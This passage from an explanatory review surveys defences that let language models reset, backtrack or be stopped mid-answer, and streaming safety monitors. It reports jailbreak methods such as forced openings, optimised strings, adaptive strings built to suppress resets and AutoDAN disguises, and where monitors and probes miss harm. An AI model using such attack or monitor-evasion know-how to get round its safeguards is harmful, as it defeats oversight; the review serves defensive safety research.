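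| Start of the answer | Better continuation | Worse continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Reset, then the safe answer | The rest of the unsafe answer |
| Safe | The rest of the safe answer | Reset, then an unsafe answer |

Both answers in a pair have the same start, so the start's probability cancels out of the comparison between them, and training doesn't directly encourage unsafe starts. The second kind of pair is less well designed because its worse answer both resets unnecessarily and ends badly, so the model can learn to avoid the bad ending without learning to avoid the reset.

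The models reset too often in the safety tests. Llama-3-8B reset in 49.9% of them and Gemma-2-2B in 60.6%, although versions trained on the same data without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% and 10.8%. Most resets therefore probably discarded safe text. In one example, the model declined to write a guide to spreading fake news, reset, and declined again. On tasks unrelated to safety, it almost never reset.

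| Model | Unsafe answers, no resets | Unsafe answers, with resets | Helpfulness, no resets | Helpfulness, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |

The benefit was larger with random sampling. At temperature 1, the share of unsafe answers rose to 14.4% for Llama without resets but only to 2.8% with them. On the safety tests, users waited an average of one second longer for the first word that wasn't later discarded, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level.

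The models had no training against attacks, but resets reduced the success of all four that Zhang and colleagues tried:

| Attack | Llama, no resets | Llama, with resets | Llama's reset rate | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, with resets | Gemma's reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
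| String optimised to prevent resets as well | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Long, fluent disguise (AutoDAN) | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The attack in the third row is adaptive, meaning it targets this defence specifically. It searches up to an hour per request for a string that makes harmful text likely and a reset unlikely at every position. It did about as well as the ordinary optimised string and worse than AutoDAN, which does not account for resets, so the adaptive result is not a worst case.

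Llama's result under AutoDAN also shows that a reset doesn't guarantee a safe answer. The model reset in 84.5% of cases, yet 37% of its answers were harmful. Even if every answer without a reset was harmful, those account for only 15.5% of all answers, so at least 21.5% were harmful despite a reset. A provider could prevent this by showing a standard refusal whenever the model resets.

### Going back only as far as the fault

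If a long, useful answer contains one offensive sentence, discarding all of it is wasteful. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark the kind of violation, repeat the faulty passage and then write a replacement. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) shortened this procedure in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, where the model names the kind of violation, gives the number of tokens to delete and continues.

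Suppose a user asks for a note to the neighbours, and the model writes "Dear neighbours, please leave the ramp clear. Only an idiot would park there." If each word or punctuation mark is one token, the insult has seven tokens. The three methods could correct it like this:

| Method | What the model writes next | Tokens the user doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Reset token, "Dear neighbours, please leave the ramp clear. Wheelchair users need it." | 17 |
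| BSAFE | Token for an insult, "Only an idiot would park there.", replacement token, "Wheelchair users need it." | 16 |
| Backtracking feedback | Token for an insult, token for "go back 7", "Wheelchair users need it." | 9 |

The user receives the same note each time. If 500 tokens had come before the insult, the reset would have wasted 508 tokens, and the other two figures would not have changed.

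With backtracking feedback, as with a reset, the deleted words stay in the model's context. The program removes them from the output, and can delay the output by a few tokens so the user never sees them. A reset late in a long answer is harder to hide, because the program must either hold back the whole answer or delete text the user has already read.

BSAFE's training data consisted of 128,000 artificial questions and answers in which the answer turned toxic at some point. In a test of 100 answers forced to go wrong partway through, Gemma2-9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases without special training, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The test closely resembles BSAFE's own training data, so the comparison favours BSAFE. Scores on mathematics barely changed, but the 2026 paper found a drawback on real chat requests, where a judge preferred the ordinary model's answer to that of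 a model trained on BSAFE's data 71.8% of the time.

Sel and colleagues also trained their Gemma model on harmful examples to test whether Qi and colleagues' protection of the first five tokens works against forced openings. With that protection, attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time on ordinary harmful requests but 80.3% of the time with forced openings. When they instead protected the model's tendency to backtrack anywhere in an answer, the rates were 3.3% and 7.7%.

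For backtracking feedback, the researchers started with good answers from the model itself and inserted a violation into each. They therefore knew exactly how far the model should go back and how the answer should continue. This data caused almost no loss of quality on chat requests. Next came reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with another language model as critic:

| What the model does | Reward |
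|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and deletes nothing | 1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | 1 |
| Deletes a violation and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was fine | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how cautious a model should be. Let q be the chance that a passage is a violation, and suppose that every correction succeeds. Deleting the passage earns 1.5q − 0.5 on average, and keeping it earns 1 − 2q. Deleting is better if

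$$q>\frac{1.5}{3.5}\approx 0.43$$

A violation followed by a successful correction also receives the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout. Training therefore does little to discourage violations that the model can delete, and one experiment suggests that the model relied on deletion. The trained model's attack success rate on harmful requests was 1%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. The trained model's rate rose to 18% when the researchers blocked the tokens for going back, and to 7% when they blocked them only in the middle of the answer.

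### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues trained models to recover at any point in an answer. They start with a refusal, cut it off at a random position and add 50 tokens of a harmful answer. For each training example, they try 32 positions and pick the one where the model seems least likely to recover. Their score for a position is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{T}\ln p(\text{harmful continuation})-\max_r\frac{1}{|r|}\ln p(r)$$

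where T is the length of the harmful continuation and r is one of four short ways to start refusing again. Dividing by length gives an average per token. If the harmful tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 and those of the best refusal 0.1, the score is 1.6. The model then learns to write the refusal from the position with the highest score.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of training:

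| Training | 50 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal | 50 as an opening | 100 as an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from worst positions | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

The second row shows recovery from a kind of error that was missing from training. Lyu and colleagues say that training on openings transfers poorly to insertions, but it still prevented almost three quarters of the 50-token attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Training on insertions protected this model against forced openings almost as well as training on the openings themselves. For Gemma-2-9B, forced openings of 50 tokens succeeded 18.1% of the time after training on insertions, compared with 13.5% after training on openings. The comparison doesn't show how much of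 the benefit came from choosing the worst position, since random positions might have worked almost as well.

### Training on flawed thoughts and draft answers

Reasoning models can be trained to recover from flawed reasoning before they answer. Peng and colleagues had tested models by making them continue another model's flawed reasoning, and they turned this test into a training method called RECAP. The model must continue from unsafe reasoning when a request is harmful and from overcautious reasoning when the request is harmless. It earns a high reward only if it overrides that reasoning and gives a suitable answer. The improvement carries over to ordinary requests, where no flawed reasoning is supplied.

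RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model could write unsafe reasoning and still be rewarded for a refusal at the end. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a reward for the reasoning itself. It uses flawed starting thoughts in half of its training data and generates the flawed thoughts for its test in the same way, so good results on that test would not show that the model can recover from unfamiliar kinds of flawed reasoning.

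In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answer-then-check training to teach models to write a hidden summary of the answer they would give, compare it with safety rules, and then answer or refuse. The idea is that a disguised request can look harmless until a model starts to answer it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognised the request in the word puzzle only after restating it.

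The training set has about 80,000 examples, though 500 worked almost as well. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Version | Safe answers, average over attacks | Safe answers under TAP, an attack not used in training | Harmless requests answered | Mathematics, coding and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% | 42.5% | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| Original with a separate filter | 78.1% | 65.8% | 92.5% | 61.6% |
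| Answer-then-check examples | 90.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| Answer-then-check with reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 57.6% |

The classifier that produced the safety scores in the table also provided a reward during reinforcement learning, but two other judges produced similar averages of 98.3% and 99.6%. The method reduced general ability somewhat. It also made a Qwen model take about a third longer to answer mathematics questions, though a version that skips the check on ordinary questions avoided most of that delay.

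The improvement from reinforcement learning may have little to do with checking. Cao and colleagues also rewarded the model for writing safe summaries, and it learned to do so even under attack, which left much less harmful content for the check to detect. The version trained only on examples is better evidence for the original idea, because its summaries could still contain harmful content.

### Erasing steps of reasoning

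*Erase to Improve* (2025) uses deletion to improve reasoning. It trains models that answer a question in several rounds of searching. If a plan, a search or a partial answer is faulty, the program erases it and the model tries again. Partial answers needed erasing more often in later rounds, which the paper attributes to accumulated errors. The later parts of a question may also be harder.

In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) apply erasing to mathematics. They divide each solution into segments, normally of 1,024 tokens, and measure the model's uncertainty in each. The measure is mostly the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with smaller terms for sudden changes and peaks. If uncertainty is much higher in a segment than in the corresponding segment of other attempts at the problem, the program deletes the segment and samples a new one from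 the same prefix. The threshold rises with each retry, and after five erasures the program keeps whatever the model writes. Unlike a reset, erasing removes the text from the model's context, so it can't influence the new segment.

Qwen3-8B averaged 58.4% on seven sets of mathematics problems with Wang and colleagues' method. They report a 6.5% improvement over the previous best method, but that figure compares their result with a method that scored 54.8%. Another method in the same table scored 56.0%, which reduces the improvement to 4.3%, or 2.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the best alternative was 2.9 points.

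Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the gain. When sudden changes in entropy were the only signal for erasing, the 4B model averaged 53.2%, about the same as the best method without erasing. It therefore matters which segments the program erases. But this method would keep a mistake that the model makes with confidence, because it detects high entropy rather than errors. The decision to erase also comes from a threshold, not from the model's assessment of its own reasoning.

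### Does the model judge its own text?

A model that resets may be reacting to a harmful request rather than to anything it has written. The false resets suggest this happens, because Zhang and colleagues' models discarded their own refusals on harmful requests but almost never reset on ordinary tasks. This can't fully explain BSAFE, because its data used questions that were not obviously harmful, so the model had to react to the toxic passage in the answer.

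Recovery also depends on how familiar the attack is. Gemma reset after 92.7% of forced openings but in only 23.5% of cases under AutoDAN, whose long prompts were unlike anything in its training. This gap suggests that the model responds to the style of the request as well as the harm in its own text.

The trial of backtracking feedback has the most useful comparison, because it tested both planted violations and the model's own. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

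| Training | Violation planted in the answer | Model's own answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61% | 25% |
| Backtracking from planted violations | 5% | 16% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on its own answers | 3% | 1% |

Training on planted violations cut their success rate by 94%, but cut the violation rate in the model's own answers by only 41%. *Synthetic Error Injection* found a similar gap in reasoning. For violations, practice on the model's own answers closed most of the gap. Even when the critic used in this practice was right 82% of the time, attack success on harmful requests was only 2% to 4%.

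Some of this ability extends to attacks absent from training. Optimised strings succeeded on 65.6% of requests with the ordinary model and 4.7% after the full training, and optimising the strings to prevent backtracking made no difference. Sel and colleagues took that adaptive attack from the work on resets, where AutoDAN's long disguises had been more effective. They tested only planted text, optimised strings and altered sampling settings, so it is unclear whether their models would backtrack under disguises like AutoDAN's.

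## Monitoring and intervention while the answer is being written

The models that Sel and colleagues trained have to detect their own violations. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and run a streaming monitor alongside it. The monitor is a classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the response partway.

### Half an answer has no settled label

Unlike ordinary safety classifiers, which classify finished answers, a streaming monitor has to classify a prefix, and the right label may depend on text the model hasn't written yet. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that starts "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a set of instructions.

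Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* why answers that turn harmful partway through complicate the training of a monitor. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. If every token gets the label of its whole answer, the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one answer and harmless in the other. The monitor's best prediction for that paragraph is then a 0.5 probability of harm, even though the paragraph is harmless.

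The monitor can also make a mistake at every token, and one false alarm ends the answer. If a is the chance of a false alarm at each token and alarms are independent, the share of harmless n-token answers that the monitor stops is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

LeCun's formula for how per-token errors accumulate also applies to a monitor's false alarms. If the monitor gives a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 tokens, it wrongly stops about 1% of 1,000-token answers and 9.5% of 10,000-token answers. To wrongly stop only 0.05% of 1,000-token answers, it could give no more than one false alarm per 2 million tokens.

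In practice, alarms on neighbouring tokens are correlated because those tokens share nearly all of their context. If false alarms come in clusters of 20 tokens, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per token wrongly stops only about 0.05% of 1,000-token answers, because it can stop each answer only once.

Many monitors wait for more than one suspicious token before stopping an answer. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless tokens, independently, stopping at the first flag would end 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers, while waiting for two flags in a row would end 0.1%. Clustering would raise the second figure, because a false flag on one token makes another on the next token more likely.

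### Training a monitor on single tokens

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained their Streaming Content Monitor on about 29,000 answers with a label for every word. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "the". Most harmful answers contained a lot of harmless text. In harmful answers to harmful requests, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were labelled harmful.

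The monitor learns to judge single tokens and the whole answer at the same time. A further penalty keeps the two judgments consistent:

$$-\ln(1-h+hm)$$

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest score of any single token. The penalty is 1.27 if h is 0.9 and m is 0.2, but 0.09 if both are 0.9. It is meant to make the token scores reflect where the answer is heading as well as what it already contains.

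The monitor stops an answer after k flagged tokens, which need not be consecutive. As k rose from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Because the count never goes down, the monitor is more likely to stop a harmless answer the longer it is. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 token in 500 and k is 5, it stops about 5% of harmless 1,000-token answers but 72% of harmless 3,000-token ones, assuming the flags are independent.

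The table compares the monitor with ordinary classifiers of the same size. F1 for harmful answers combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught. Each score in the table is the average of this F1 and the equivalent F1 for harmless answers, and a perfect score is 100.

| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, whole answer | Ordinary classifier, answer in progress | Streaming Content Monitor |
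|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

On average, the monitor had processed 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it. It caught about half of the harmful answers within their first 10%. The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. That rate of false alarms would be far too high for a commercial product, but more than a third of the harmless answers in the data were replies to harmful requests, and such replies are unusually hard to judge.

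When the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier had only part of an answer, it performed almost exactly as if it were judging the request. It scored 78.6 and wrongly stopped 36.8% of harmless answers. In this data, a program that flagged every answer to a harmful request, and nothing else, would score about 78.3 and wrongly stop 37.5% of harmless answers.

The Streaming Content Monitor does much better than that, so it must use the answer itself, but it may partly rely on writing style. About 40% of the harmful answers that Li and colleagues initially collected came from one model without safety training, which supplied none of the harmless answers.

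### Labels from sampled continuations

Qwen3Guard, a family of open monitors from Alibaba's Qwen team, gets its token labels by resampling. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, cut an unsafe answer after each token and had several models write continuations. A token counts as the start of the unsafe part if it is the first to meet two conditions:

- at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial
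- a judge model that sees only the text so far also calls it unsafe.

The first condition resembles Bigelow and colleagues' measure of where an outcome becomes likely. This condition isn't enough by itself, because a harmless sentence can make harmful continuations very likely. The second condition prevents the monitor from stopping an answer for something the model has not yet written.

The monitor flags an answer when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Its F1 scores are about two points below those of a version that reads whole answers. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe answers, and the monitor's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Answers with a chain of thought were harder, and the monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

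### A cheap probe backed by a second classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a program generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which gives the classifiers their name. The 2025 version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe its successor, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

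The first stage is a probe on activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

To deal with harmless openings, the researchers changed how much each token counts in training. If zₜ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of token t is

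$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose the probe scores each token in the harmless first paragraph of a harmful answer at −4 and each token in the harmful part at 4. A token in the first paragraph then gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of a token in the harmful part, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating that paragraph as harmless. The same weighting penalises false alarms heavily. If a harmless answer has 999 tokens scored at −4 and one at 4, that one token gets 75% of the weight.

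When the probe's score passes a threshold during generation, a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with hired testers trying to break each one:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
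|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final design uses by far the least compute and was the hardest to break, although its vulnerability figure is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Two of the other designs refused less often. The final design's 0.05% refusal rate would mean one stop per 2 million tokens if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, and some of those stops were presumably correct.

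These figures don't show how early the system stops an answer. In separate tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, but a flag at any point in the answer counted as a success.

### A monitor that judged the request

Astroware AI makes HaloGuard 2.0, an open monitor with 0.8 billion parameters. Lenin and colleagues warn that a monitor can score well without using the answer. In their first training set of 478,532 answers, 97.8% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token. A monitor trained on this data rarely has to find the point where a harmless answer turns harmful.

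They tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the monitor gave these results:

| Answers flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The timing of the flags suggests that the monitor judged the request rather than the answers. In the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began. Lenin and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the zero in the last row, since a monitor that used the answers should sometimes get a pair the wrong way round. That is weaker evidence, because a good monitor that used the answers would rarely do so.

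A prompt check can still be useful as a separate safeguard. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied these probes on prompts only. A prompt check can't catch an answer that turns harmful after an innocent request.

The remedy was a second round of training on 106,043 answers. Each safe answer has an unsafe twin that responds to the same request, uses similar words and has a similar length. About half of the unsafe answers begin with harmless text. Two failed attempts show why the details matter:

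- Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding unsafe twins, halved the rate of false alarms. But the monitor also caught 17 percentage points fewer harmful answers, because it began to treat whole topics as safe.
- When different models wrote the two twins, the monitor got 88% of pairs right, but its average F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. It had probably learned to tell the writers apart.

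The released monitor averages the parameters of the first version with those of a copy given the second round of training. Its F1 on the six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. It still flagged 14.3% of the harmless answers and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. These tests contain many borderline cases, so the rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the first version's mistakes on these tests to decide what new training data to generate.

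Averaging reduced detection of harm that begins partway through an answer. In an earlier round, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of such cases and the average caught 47.6%, although the average had the better F1.

HaloGuard stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The first condition is meant to catch harmful answers that are only one token long, which a rule that needed two tokens would miss. On one H100 data-centre chip, the monitor takes about 24 milliseconds to process one token from each of 64 answers at once. It causes no delay as long as the model takes longer than that to write each token.

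### Reopening the model's turn

A chat model's input contains a fixed marker at the start of each of the model's turns. During safety training, refusals nearly always come right after this marker. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang et al.) uses this association to make the model reconsider in the middle of an answer.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, a program copies the answer so far and adds the marker. The model writes up to 20 tokens from there. If they contain a refusal, the program stops the original answer and shows the refusal. If not, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. The harmful text is still in the model's context, but the model no longer has to continue it because it is starting a new turn. This gives it an opportunity to refuse, as Claude did at the end of the sentence in Lindsey and colleagues' example.

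A second version generates no extra text and instead applies a probe to the activations at the inserted marker. As the answers grew longer, harmful ones became easier to distinguish from harmless ones at the marker, but harder to distinguish at the last token of the answer itself.

Claude Sonnet 4, which refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests after 100 forced tokens, refused over 95% after 500 when the researchers reinserted the marker. For Gemma-2-9B, these are the refusal rates after 500 forced tokens on four sets of harmful requests:

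| Method | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% |
| Recovery training, as in Qi and colleagues | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Marker and short continuation | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Marker and probe | 99.7% to 100% |

The probe stayed close to 100% in all the models tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also detected harmful answers that began without any forced text. The probe cut the success rate of disguised or optimised requests to Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to about 2%.

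Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier took nearly half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The version with a short continuation takes more compute, because writing 20 extra tokens after every 100 increases the amount of text the model generates by a fifth, but it doesn't need access to the model's activations.

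### Restoring a refusal signal

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) changes the activations directly. It measures two signals with a tool that links activations to the words they make more likely later on. One signal is for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other is for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Scores are in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests.

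The refusal and harm signals both weaken as the model processes a forced opening. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal has fallen to the level of a harmless request, while the harm signal is still above that level, which fits Kwon's probe results.

J-Anchor measures both signals just before the answer starts and sets a target for the refusal signal:

$$\text{target}=\rho\times\max(\text{refusal before the answer},\ \text{harm before the answer})$$

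The constant ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Suppose the refusal signal is 1.5 before the answer, the harm signal is 2 and ρ is 3. The target is then 6. If the refusal signal has dropped to 0.5 at some point in the forced opening, the program adds 5.5. This pushes the signal well above its original level, although Yang and colleagues call it restoration. Once the model is writing its own text, the program intervenes only if the signal falls below that original level.

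J-Anchor switches on only if the request's average risk score is above 0.75 before the answer begins. The table compares it with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment, as Yang and colleagues tested them. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Method | Attack success, short opening | Attack success, 500 tokens | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
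| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| | Marker and continuation | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| | Marker and probe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| | J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | None | 82.7% | 92.3% | 12.0% |
| | Marker and continuation | 0.0% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| | Marker and probe | 4.8% | 8.9% | 60.4% |
| | J-Anchor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
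| | Marker and continuation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| | Marker and probe | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| | J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

All three methods work against long forced openings, but they differ greatly in how many harmless requests they refuse. Zhang and colleagues had reported much lower rates for Any-Depth Alignment than Yang and colleagues did. On the same harmless requests, with Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found false alarms in 6.2% of cases with the short continuation and 0.4% with the probe. Part of the gap arises because Yang and colleagues also count requests that the model would refuse anyway. The two teams also tested different models, and the probe's result on Llama-3.1-8B is close to what the original work would predict. The probe therefore seems to work better on some models than on others, although Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

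J-Anchor was weaker on Qwen3-8B, where attacks still succeeded 3.8% of the time with a short opening and 11.5% with a 500-token one. The refusal signal also matters more in some models than in others. Pushing the activations in random directions failed to stop most of the long attacks in Llama and both Qwen models, but it worked almost as well as J-Anchor in Gemma-4. As in Kwon's experiments, any large enough disturbance can sometimes stop a model from continuing a forced opening.

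J-Anchor barely changed accuracy in mathematics, but this is little evidence of how it affects a model's writing, because it activates only when a request looks risky, and an ordinary mathematics problem shouldn't. For the same reason, J-Anchor never activates when an innocent request leads to an answer that gradually becomes harmful. Of the methods compared here, only a monitor that evaluates the answer itself can catch this kind of drift.

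### Stopping, rewinding and steering

A program that detects harmful text can rewind the answer instead of ending it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also tests this approach, using a method called CARE that holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the monitor flags them, the program goes back, prompts the model to reflect on what it was writing and lets it try again, up to five times. The share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with thinking mode off and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it on. A judge model also rated the answers' quality higher.

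| Intervention | What the user may already have seen | Delay | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Everything before the alarm | None if the monitor keeps up | The answer ends |
| Rewinding | Nothing harmful if the monitor reacts within 40 tokens | 70 to 101 extra tokens on average | The model rewrites a short passage |
| Reinserting the marker | Everything before the next check | 20 tokens or 25 milliseconds per check | A refusal replaces the answer |
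| Steering with J-Anchor | Nothing harmful if it works from the start | No extra tokens | The model may refuse a harmless request |

Stopping the answer is the simplest intervention, but it leaves the most text on the screen. If a monitor stops a 1,000-token answer after 18%, 180 tokens are already on the screen. If the monitor checks every 100 tokens, harmful text continues for an average of about 50 tokens before the next check. A short buffer solves much of this problem in either case. At 50 tokens per second, holding back 40 tokens delays the start of the answer by less than a second.

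False alarms do the least harm with rewinding, because the user loses a few seconds instead of the answer, so rewinding can use a more sensitive monitor than stopping can. But rewinding leaves the earlier text in place. If that text already commits the model to a bad answer, each new attempt starts with the same problem. With Zhang and colleagues' reset token, the model instead restarts the whole answer.

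### Why these monitors don't catch factual errors

None of the monitors described here checks for ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong sum or a wrong birthday. The closest category in Qwen3Guard covers deliberate falsehoods that could deceive the public about governments, historical events and public figures.

Factual errors are harder to monitor because a false date looks like a true one. A monitor needs either the right answer or some sign that the model is unsure, and in Chakrabarti's measurements the signs of uncertainty were weaker for claims that came after a first false one. Stopping is a poor response to an error in reasoning, since the model may correct a wrong step a few sentences later. For questions with known answers, researchers could adapt Qwen3Guard's labelling method. They would check whether sampled continuations reach the right answer, rather than whether they are harmful,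 and train a monitor to recognise the point after which most continuations do not reach it. A program could then rewind to just before that point.
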